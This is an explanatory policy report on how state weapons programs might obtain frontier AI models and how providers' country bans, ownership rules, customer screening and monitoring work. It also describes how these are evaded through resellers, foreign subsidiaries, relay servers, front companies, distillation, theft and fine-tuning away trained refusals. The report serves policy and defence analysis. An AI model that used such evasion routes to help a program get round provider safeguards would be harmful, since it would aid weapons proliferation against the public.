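# State access to frontier AI models for weapons-relevant work

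## What a weapons program would use an AI model for, and four ways to get one

Frontier AI models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, summarise scientific papers, write software and analyse data for millions of ordinary customers. An institute developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons for a government, usually in secret, could use them for the same tasks. Governments and AI companies have tried to prevent this with country bans, customer checks, export licences and limits on the sale of advanced chips. Whether a given control works depends on how the institute gets its model. It can rent one from a foreign company, download one, build one, or copy someone else's.

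### What sets a state program apart

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the unclassified part of a yearly report to Congress, defines a state biological program as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain biological agents for use, or potential use, as a weapon. Such a program would probably include at least one of the following: work on agents or on devices to spread them, production plants, military training or plans, and actual or attempted use. With the nouns changed, the State Department's wording also serves as a working definition for chemical and nuclear programs.

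The Department believes that Iran's government still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes and could turn legitimate public health research to weapons on demand. It does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option. A real vaccine laboratory and a dormant weapons program may therefore share a building, a budget and a staff list, and an AI company with a customer in that building cannot tell the two apart any better than the Department can.

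A state biological weapons program has trained people, laboratories, money and time, unlike the lone amateur that much public writing on AI and biological weapons has in mind. Governments treat the trained people as a proliferation risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict*, the United States gave former weapons scientists in Iraq and Libya civilian projects so that their expertise would not spread. Russia spent millions of dollars renovating a single military institute at Sergiyev Posad, a former Soviet centre for turning viruses into weapons, and the work went on through 2024. State programs can also last for decades, which terrorist cells rarely do. The State Department dates North Korea's biological capabilities to the 1960s at the latest, and China's past program from the 1950s to at least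 the late 1980s.

State chemical and biological weapons programs have to operate in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, had 189 member states in December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the equivalent chemical treaty has 193. Nearly any government with such a program is therefore violating a treaty it joined, and governments try to hide that. Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet biological weapons program. Albania joined the chemical treaty in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of mustard agent until 2003, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. International inspectors verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026)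 recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Governments can be more open about nuclear programs once they have succeeded. In September 2024, for example, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a uranium enrichment plant.

The State Department's April 2025 compliance report, the latest available, assesses that North Korea and Russia have offensive biological programs. It lists China and Iran as "compliance concerns", its term for cases where the facts or the law remain uncertain. The Department covers chemical weapons in a companion report. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the Department found Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach in the 2022 round. In July 2025 the United States accused Russia of using chemical munitions in Ukraine and repeated its determination that Sudan had used chemical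 weapons (United States, 2025). China maintains that it complies with the biological treaty and never had an active program, Russia reports "nothing new to declare" each year, and Iran has admitted only to defensive studies.

That list is one government's judgment, and much of the evidence behind it is secret. It also tracks only treaty members, so it leaves out North Korea on chemical weapons. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria's new government is cleaning up the old one's chemical weapons program.

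### What the model would do all day

Most of the work in a weapons program is the ordinary desk work of any large technical organisation. Staff search the published literature and summarise it, often in several languages. They write and fix the software that runs instruments, and clean and analyse the data the instruments produce. They plan experiments and work out why earlier ones failed. Engineers design and simulate things before building them. An institute that buys equipment abroad also needs specifications, catalogue comparisons, purchase orders and customs forms. This work matters enough that in 2024 the United States sanctioned three organisations and two individuals for procuring items for the military institutes behind Russia's chemical and biological programs.

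A general model can help with all of these. Biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on protein or genome data instead of general text, can also help with design and simulation. AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, is a well-known civilian example.

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a Harvard policy report from the Belfer Center, describes the nearest danger as "barrier reduction", in which models help people search literature, reason through laboratory procedures and troubleshoot, and so replace knowledge that once took decades to acquire. That argument is about inexperienced actors, whereas a state program already employs people with that knowledge. It would more plausibly gain speed, help in specialisms where it is short of staff, and perhaps secrecy, since a small cleared team that can write its own software need not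 bring in outsiders. This is an inference from how such organisations work, and there is little public evidence on it.

A model also cannot supply a laboratory. The Belfer Center counts equipment, trained personnel and experimental validation among the remaining barriers, though it thinks they are weakening. On its page about China, the State Department judges that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, but probably can use publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. "Publicly available" covers both models that users rent and models they download, which are very different for control purposes.

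### Weights, training and compute

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can run the model.

Developers set a model's weights through training. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Running the trained model does not change its weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen data, which costs far less than training a new one.

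The cost of all this comes as compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per weight per text fragment, and running at about two. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion weights and a training text of 10 trillion fragments:

- Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Reading 3 million fragments, roughly 300 scientific papers: 2 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

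A good data-centre chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed the training takes one chip 190 years, or a thousand chips about ten weeks, while the reading takes one chip ten minutes. Real chips run well below their rated speed and frontier models can be much larger, but the most important figure is the ratio of training to reading, which is ten million to one here. So a state that cannot afford to train a strong model may easily be able to afford to run one.

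Developers distribute models in two ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model's weights. These models are also loosely called "open-source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the term is often inaccurate because many developers publish the weights without the training data and code.

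The difference determines which safeguards, the measures a provider takes against harmful use, still apply. Some are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, through filters that check questions and answers and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. A hosted model has both kinds, but a downloaded one has only the first, which gives little protection against a determined user, who can change the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something else.

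### Four routes

Renting is the simplest way to get a model. The program, or someone acting for it, opens an account with a foreign provider and pays by the month or by usage. This gives the program immediate access to a strong model, but not ownership of it.

The program can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, held more than 200,000 text-generating models, and that some of the ten most popular were about 400 times the size of others. Hardware costs therefore vary widely. A developer cannot recall a model after release. It can attach a licence that forbids military use, but someone has to enforce it, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models despite such a clause.

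A state can build a model at home, training it from scratch with its own chips, data and engineers, and nobody abroad needs to know what it is for. Governments can also pool their efforts. The partnership treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 commits them to develop cooperation in fields that include biology and artificial intelligence, but it does not show that they have shared a model.

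A state can copy a closed model that the owner never meant to share, either by distillation or by theft. In distillation, the copier sends the closed model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In theft, an intruder or an insider takes the weights, or technical secrets that would help to recreate them. On October 19, 2026, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology, according to *Sanctions Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and credited the country's progress to its own investment. Trade secrets do not necessarily include weights, and the case is a commercial one that does not involve a weapons program.

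The routes overlap. Distillation begins with rented access, since the copier has to query the model. A "home-built" model may be a downloaded one with some fine-tuning.

### Five questions

The four routes differ in how capable the model is, whether it refuses requests, who sees the queries, who can cut off access, and how many chips and staff the program needs. No route is best on all five, and a program mostly has to trade capability and low chip and staff needs against secrecy and independence.

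| | Rent | Download | Build | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best that the provider will sell | Some months behind the best closed models | Whatever the state's chips and engineers allow | The original's, if stolen; usually less, if distilled |
| Refusals | Trained refusals, filters and monitoring | Trained refusals only, which the owner can change | Only those that the builder wants | No outside filters; some trained refusals may carry over |
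| Who sees the queries | The provider | Nobody abroad | Nobody abroad | The provider during distillation, then nobody abroad |
| Who can cut it off | The provider, at any time | Nobody, for a model already in hand | Nobody, though chip suppliers can slow the next one | The provider during distillation, then nobody |
| Chips and staff | Almost none | Enough to run it | Enough to train it, by far the most | For distillation, enough to train a smaller model; for theft, skilled intruders and enough chips to run it |

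As a harmless example, suppose a government agricultural institute wants a review of 300 papers on drought tolerance in sorghum.

If the program rents access to a model, one researcher can finish the review in an afternoon by uploading the papers, asking her questions and paying a small bill. The provider's servers receive every question and paper, along with her payment details and some indication of where she is. Safeguards won't block questions about sorghum, but if the provider decides that it does not serve her country or her employer, it will close the account before the review is finished.

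An engineer first has to set up a downloaded model. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the hypothetical model above takes up 200 gigabytes, more than many single chips can hold, so the institute needs a proper server and someone to maintain it. After that, the review takes ten chip-minutes in theory, and the questions stay inside the institute. The reading list might still be exposed, because the institute has to get 300 papers from somewhere and publishers' websites record downloads.

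Building a model for one literature review would take 190 chip-years of training for ten minutes of reading. It makes sense only when a government wants a model for thousands of jobs, most of them unrelated to sorghum or weapons. In that case the institute is one of many users, and someone else has paid for the model.

Copying a model would make almost as little sense at this scale. The institute would need a spy to steal one. To distil one, it would have to send the provider far more questions than the review needs, which would likely attract attention, and then find chips for the training.

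## Country bans by AI providers and how they are circumvented

A state program that rents a model depends on a company that may refuse to sell to it. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, each publish a list of the countries they serve and refuse customers elsewhere. If these bans worked perfectly, none of the four governments in the State Department's biological weapons findings could rent a model from any of the three.

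### Where the companies refuse service

The table compares Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* as of April 2026 with the June 2026 lists from OpenAI and Google for developers who build on their models.

| Customer's location | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria | No | No | No |
| Myanmar | No | Yes | No |
| Sudan | No | Yes | Yes |
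| Ethiopia, Libya, Yemen | No | Yes | Yes |
| India, Israel, Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Outside the top row, the lists have little to do with weapons. The United States has accused both Myanmar and Sudan of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet OpenAI serves both and Google serves Sudan. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does, but none of the three companies bans them. Several past or present weapons programs have therefore never faced a country ban.

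Access can also depend on the product. Google's list covers the Gemini API and a website for trying it out, and Google refers developers in countries not on the list to Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. In March 2026 Google said it would open the Gemini web app to everyone in Hong Kong, according to Caixin Global (2026), but Hong Kong was still missing from the list in June. ChatGPT and Claude remained unavailable in Hong Kong late in the year, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*.

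OpenAI and Google give no reasons on these pages. OpenAI does not publish a list of the countries it refuses, so customers have to check whether theirs is missing from the supported list. Anthropic cites legal, regulatory and security risks, and explained the last of these when it tightened its policy in September 2025.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company from a banned country can get around a country ban by setting up a subsidiary in a permitted one. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a place that Anthropic does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place.

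Under Anthropic's rule, a Singapore firm loses access if a Shanghai company owns 60% of it. If the Shanghai company owns only 40%, the firm passes the ownership test, but Anthropic could still refuse it on the broader ground of control. The test is harder to apply when stakes have to be added up through several layers of companies. Read literally, the rule also covers the Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian company, because it refers to every unsupported place.

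Anthropic argued that governments like China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that being based abroad does not protect a company from this pressure. A foreign subsidiary could therefore use Claude to build products that end up serving a hostile military. Anthropic also worried that such firms would distil Claude to build competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that no major US AI company had imposed such a ban before, and that it also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud services.

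### The Singapore subsidiaries

OpenAI and Google did not follow. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that both had supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which OpenAI and Google confirmed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba is fighting its listing in court.

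The sales were legal. US rules restricted access from China but did not broadly cover the overseas subsidiaries of listed firms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026). The 1260H list does not by itself bar American companies from selling to the firms on it. Washington had begun to control access to a few models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but had no general ban on selling advanced AI software to Chinese companies.

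OpenAI replied that it blocks access from mainland China but lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its tools in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it added. It had also suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Google said it offers its services in Hong Kong and Singapore on condition that customers do not distil its models. It conceded that geographic limits alone cannot prevent distillation, according to 최's Korean account, *오픈AI·구글, 美 국방부 블랙리스트 中 기업에 AI 모델 판매*. The same account quotes Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, saying that companies headquartered in China should not get the most advanced models anywhere in the world.

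The disagreement is partly about whether it is better to watch a known customer or exclude it. OpenAI can point out that it knew who the Alibaba users were, noticed suspicious activity and cut them off. Anthropic's experience gives that argument some support, because demand continued despite exclusion. A week before the Singapore story, the Financial Times had reported that Ant, the Chinese payments company, gave its staff corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, while ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other firms got access through cloud platforms. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, none of this reportedly broke US or Chinese law, but it did breach Anthropic's terms.

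The case for monitoring known customers is weaker for weapons work than for distillation, however. Providers can detect distillation in a customer's traffic, but a few scientists borrowing a conglomerate's corporate account would look like any other employees, and the provider would have no particular reason to ask whom they were working for.

Anthropic has since enforced its rule more strictly. It stepped up detection in July and has demanded government-issued identity documents from the holders of suspicious accounts. It also briefly suspended the corporate account of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, which then cut off access for its Hong Kong staff in August. The Business Times reports that Goldman Sachs had done the same in April, even for employees only visiting the city. Late in the year, Anthropic still barred Chinese-controlled businesses.

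### What a provider can check

Providers have to infer who a customer is from a few signals, each of which measures something slightly different from what they want to know.

A provider can enforce a country ban by checking the internet address a request comes from. This stops someone in Tehran who simply opens the website, but not someone who sends requests through a server in a permitted country, because the provider sees the server's address. The check also blocks some legitimate customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns travellers that they may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, and that the error can persist after they get home.

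**Payment.** OpenAI blocks customers who use payment methods from outside its supported countries. This is harder to evade than a location check because banks usually verify their cardholders' identities. The block doesn't stop purchases that a foreign subsidiary or an intermediary makes with its own money.

OpenAI verifies a phone number before it issues an account's first API key, and it blocks internet-based numbers. This makes opening accounts in bulk slower and more expensive, but it does not reveal who uses an account afterwards.

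**Ownership.** Companies have registrations and shareholders, so a provider can check whether a corporate customer has a banned parent. This is the only one of the four checks that could have flagged the Singapore subsidiaries, which were in a permitted location. It can be applied to corporate accounts like Ant's, but not to personal subscriptions like those of ByteDance's engineers, which have no shareholders to look up. It also relies on accurate ownership records, which a government using a front company will falsify.

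OpenAI originally combined the first and third checks, requiring new users to have both an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether this kept scientists in banned countries from using ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts, trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, and ran it on papers from three preprint servers. By August 2023 about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the countries without legal access. Most of the papers from those countries were Chinese. The gap appeared before Ernie Bot, the first major legal Chinese chatbot, opened to the public, so Chinese authors were probably not just using a domestic substitute.

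The ban may have reduced use, since scientists who write in a second language might otherwise have used ChatGPT even more. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher where OpenAI refused service. Their classifier detects help with writing, which is very different from help with experiments, and OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024. Still, these were ordinary academics without the help of an intelligence service, and the two checks do not seem to have slowed them down much.

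### Resellers

Customers in banned countries can use resellers, as well as foreign subsidiaries and shared or personal accounts. A reseller holds accounts with the provider and passes its own customers' requests through them, so the provider sees the reseller and not the person making the request.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often research projects use resellers to reach hosted models. Among 2,113 papers with public code from two major 2024 AI conferences, it found 92 projects that called hosted models, of which 21 (about 23%) used a reseller. A search for the resellers' addresses in other public code found 17 services in 187 papers, most by authors in places where providers restrict access, such as China. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had shut down by the time the paper was finished.

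Estimates of the whole market are much rougher. Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives a figure of "over 10,800" in its summary, about a seventh of the number in its headline, so both are hard to rely on. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district told The Information that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

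Selling such access is technically illegal in China too, because AI services there must register with the government and pass a security assessment. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* explains that small sellers mostly escape punishment but face more risk as they grow. Account suppliers and access sellers form a layered chain in which most participants never deal with each other directly. A provider that closes an account therefore removes one link and may learn very little about the customers at the far end.

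Customers of these resellers do not always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues compared patterns in the answers from 24 model offerings at three resellers with those of known models, and 11 did not match the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, one of Google's Gemini models scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, ran a similar test on 20 resellers of two recent frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap resellers behaved differently from the official service, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Some results changed when the researchers repeated the test, so a mismatch is weak evidence against any single reseller, but a low price does seem to make one more likely.

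### Do the bans keep weapons programs out?

Almost all of this evidence is about companies and academics, who wanted cheap or convenient access and had only modest reasons to hide. A weapons program would be more careful, have far more help, and need much less access. If 20 scientists at an institute each asked a model 50 questions every working day, they would ask about 250,000 questions a year. That is around a hundredth of the traffic in the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's AI lab, which involved tens of millions of exchanges through thousands of fake accounts. The institute's traffic would also look like that of a small engineering firm.

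An institute in a banned country can place its users in a permitted one. Governments have embassies, trading companies and students abroad, and a question typed in Singapore or Dubai passes every check based on location. Country bans almost certainly do not make it impossible for a determined government to rent a frontier model.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that bans make renting a model less attractive to a program that has to stay secret, because the easy ways around them are risky. An anonymous reseller can read every question that passes through its servers, and might keep the questions, sell them or work for a foreign intelligence service. It might also secretly supply a worse model than the one the program paid for. Using an overseas subsidiary or a team abroad avoids the reseller but creates a paper trail and requires more people to know about the arrangement. These problems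 matter much more to a government that denies having a weapons program than to an engineer who wants help with code.

Country bans also make it easier for a provider to act once it has noticed something suspicious. Anthropic's commercial contract limits use to supported countries, so a customer in an unsupported country, or with a prohibited owner, is in breach whatever they asked the model. OpenAI reserves the right to block people who offer access from unsupported countries, including resellers. Showing a breach of these terms is much easier than proving that someone is developing weapons, which the State Department often cannot do even with the intelligence community's help. But a user whose account is closed learns to be more careful with the next one.

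How much these bans deter a weapons program depends on what other models it could use. The Decoder doubted in 2025 that Anthropic's ownership rule would have much effect in China, where firms already had strong domestic models. A Chinese weapons institute could reasonably decide that those models are good enough and never open a foreign account.

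## Screening customers for state front companies

Country and ownership bans work best against customers who are open about where they come from. A weapons program can hide its origin by using a front company, a firm that buys on behalf of a government user it does not name. Weapons programs bought laboratory supplies and machine parts this way long before AI, so there is a record of what sellers noticed and missed.

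### Two programs that bought commercially

In the 1980s Iraq's biological weapons program got much of its material through ordinary orders. The American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit that supplies microbes to researchers, shipped anthrax bacteria and other pathogens to Iraqi customers in 1986 and 1988 under licences from the US Commerce Department. One customer was an import office in Iraq's trade ministry, and UN inspectors later found that it was buying for the weapons program. The seller knew it was dealing with the Iraqi government, but not which part of the government would end up with the bacteria.

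In 1988 Iraq also imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mix in which laboratories grow bacteria, and later said it was for diagnosing hospital patients. UN inspectors calculated that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted nearly two centuries. Much of the medium came in drums far bigger than a diagnostic laboratory would order. A supplier could have noticed the size of the drums, but each supplier saw only its own sales. The inspectors did not compare the national total with the stated use until 1995.

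The second case is the nuclear supply network headed by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work. The network sold enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. For the Libyan order, an associate of Khan's in Dubai hired a Malaysian engineering firm, Scomi Precision Engineering, to make metal components. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy and found crates of Scomi's parts on board. Scomi said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted this. The firm had the technical drawings but apparently did not know who the final user was.

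Both buyers would have passed an identity check, since one was a government ministry and the other a real trading company. The evidence was in their orders, one for more growth medium than the hospitals needed and the other for parts that an enrichment specialist might have recognised. An AI provider has less evidence of this kind, because a weapons institute's questions would not stand out by their volume.

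### A full check, step by step

Banks use "know your customer" (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants. In a hypothetical case, a data-analysis firm in Dubai asks an AI provider for accounts for ten staff and says it works for hospitals, but its real client is a weapons institute in another country.

The provider can first check the identity of the person who fills in the form by asking for a passport and comparing its photograph with a live image. OpenAI checks the government ID of applicants for its life-sciences models and asks for basic business information. Anthropic asks for identity documents only in certain situations, according to AI Productivity's *Claude May Ask Users to Verify Their Identity in Certain Situations*. ID checks are good at stopping one person from opening thousands of accounts under made-up names. But they would not stop the manager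 of the Dubai firm, who has a genuine passport, and they reveal little about who she works for.

Next, the provider can check the company's registration, its address, how long it has existed and whether it seems to have any business. A firm registered last month, with no website and no staff, should raise questions.

The provider then has to identify the firm's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the company register. Some countries keep public registers of beneficial owners, but others keep them closed or have none, so a provider often has only the customer's own declaration. Front companies exist to hide who owns them, so checking ownership is the most important step and also the one where the provider has the worst information.

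Once the provider has the names, it can search for them on the restricted-party lists. The US government combines its main lists into one searchable Consolidated Screening List. A search costs almost nothing, but it finds only parties the government has already listed. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that some companies have got around the lists by forming affiliates to trade under other names.

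The fifth step is to check the stated use. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose consistent with the applicant's institutional mission. "Hospital data analysis" is consistent with a data-analysis firm, so the Dubai applicant meets this requirement. The provider would learn more by asking which hospitals and calling one of them, because that would produce the first evidence in the process that did not come from the applicant.

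After a customer signs up, the provider can monitor how they use the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that its Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn, limit, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts whose use could have supported biological weapons development. The report covered five cases, including possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties (McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). In one case, requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life scientists, among them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). Checking the platform's own registration would have shown nothing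 about the virologists, but Anthropic found the pattern in how the model was used.

This is some of the best public evidence that monitoring can detect what sign-up checks miss. However, it comes only from Anthropic, and "could support" does not establish that any government ordered the work. There is also no way to count the accounts that Anthropic did not notice.

Providers also need to re-check customers after approving them, because companies change hands. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to report any material change to what they said on the form, and let OpenAI demand more documents at any point. This works for customers who want to comply, but for others the provider has to repeat the ownership and list searches itself. The published terms do not commit OpenAI to doing so on any schedule.

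The last step is to report suspicious customers to the authorities. A US bank that suspects a client of a crime has to file a report with the Treasury, which can compare it with reports from other banks. AI providers appear to have no general equivalent of this system. They can choose to tell the authorities, but if they only close the account, the front company can apply to another provider that has no record of the problem.

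### The Affiliates Rule

US export law also considers ownership. The Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, software or technology. Historically, a parent company's listing did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, issued the Affiliates Rule to change that. Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners once they hold at least 50% of it. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the rule also counts owners on the Military End User List and owners under certain US sanctions.

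The arithmetic has a few turns:

- Two Entity List companies hold 30% and 20% of a firm. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers the firm, although neither stake would be enough alone.
- A listed company owns 50% of firm B, and B owns 50% of firm C. The rule covers B, and B then counts as a restricted owner, so it covers C too. The listed company's indirect share of C is only 25%.
- A listed company owns 40% of a firm and appoints most of its board. The rule does not cover the firm, because it depends on ownership and not on control.

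The second case follows from BIS's summary in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. In the third, such ties may still justify a closer look, according to National Law Review. The rule also does not cover American companies, even those that a listed party owns outright. An exporter who knows that a listed party has a stake, but not how large it is, must find out, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies before going ahead.

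The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced the rule for about six weeks, then suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal in which China suspended its new export controls on rare earth minerals. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027, the day the US–China trade truce is due to run out. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. BIS expected the first year's suspension to reduce licence applications by only 245. This may be because the rule affects few transactions, or because many exporters would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply for a licence.

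Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would do little to restrict access to hosted AI models, because it governs exports of controlled items and a customer who queries a hosted model generally does not receive one. The rule does not use the 1260H list, so that list would not bring the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent under the rule. It also cannot help with a front company whose listed owner does not appear in any records.

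The BIS ownership rule offers AI providers a ready-made standard, which differs from Anthropic's in two ways. The BIS rule covers a firm if a listed owner holds exactly half of it, while Anthropic's numerical test requires more than half. Anthropic also refuses firms on the basis of board control alone, which is not enough under the BIS rule.

### Why most flagged customers are innocent

Front companies are rare among an AI company's customers, so even a good screening system can flag far more legitimate customers than fronts. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of which 20 are fronts, and its check flags 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 18 fronts and about 10,000 legitimate customers. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published a count of front companies with AI accounts.

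The check finds 18 of the 20 fronts. It also flags 1% of the other 999,980 customers, or about 10,000. Roughly one in 560 flagged customers is a front.

Now suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged customers only, with the same two error rates.

| | Fronts | Other customers | Chance that a customer in this group is a front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 999,980 | 1 in 50,000 |
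| After the first check | 18 | about 10,000 | 1 in about 560 |
| After the second check | about 16 | about 100 | 1 in 7 |

The second check makes the results usable, because closing accounts after the first check alone would cut off about 10,000 honest customers along with 18 fronts. If the second check takes two hours per customer, the provider needs about 20,000 hours of work, or ten people for a year, which a large AI company can afford.

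The improvement depends on the second check using different evidence. Suppose the first check flags firms in Dubai with foreign owners, and the second looks at location and ownership again. The second check will flag the same innocent firms and again miss a front with forged ownership papers. A call to a client, a site visit or a tip from an intelligence service is stronger evidence because the applicant does not control it. Even then, six out of seven firms still under suspicion are innocent. Those odds justify asking for more documents, but probably not reporting all of the firms to a government as weapons buyers.

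The 90% detection rate is also optimistic. Governments can issue genuine passports and set up working companies, so a provider might catch only 30% of fronts. It would then catch six fronts and still have 10,000 false alarms.

AI companies already struggle with false alarms when they screen users' questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some biology questions to a less capable model as a precaution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85% in testing, and that users should see far fewer of them on everyday matters such as interpreting lab results. The cause is similar to that of false alarms in customer screening, since very few of the people asking about biology are dangerous.

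### Trusted access for scientists

Providers can improve their chances of detecting front companies by checking fewer customers more thoroughly. In a trusted-access program, the provider gives ordinary users a model with strict safeguards and relaxes them for organisations it has vetted. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such programs.

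Continuing the example, suppose 5,000 organisations apply for relaxed biology safeguards, including ten of the 20 fronts. The same first check flags nine fronts and about 50 other organisations. About one in seven flagged organisations is a front, which matches the result of two rounds of checks on the whole customer base, and the provider has only about 59 cases to review. The ten fronts that did not apply remain undetected, but they can use only the restricted model.

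OpenAI has at least two levels of access for biology. The lower one relaxes restrictions on its mainstream models for vetted organisations. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. They must also agree to internal controls, such as channels for reporting misconduct and a named person responsible for insider threats, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

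The higher level is GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says it has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September. The latest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but differs in what it will answer and who may use it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It refused 9.4% of a set of biological-risk questions, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests for help making biological weapons. Companies and universities go through business verification and compliance checks. Governments have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

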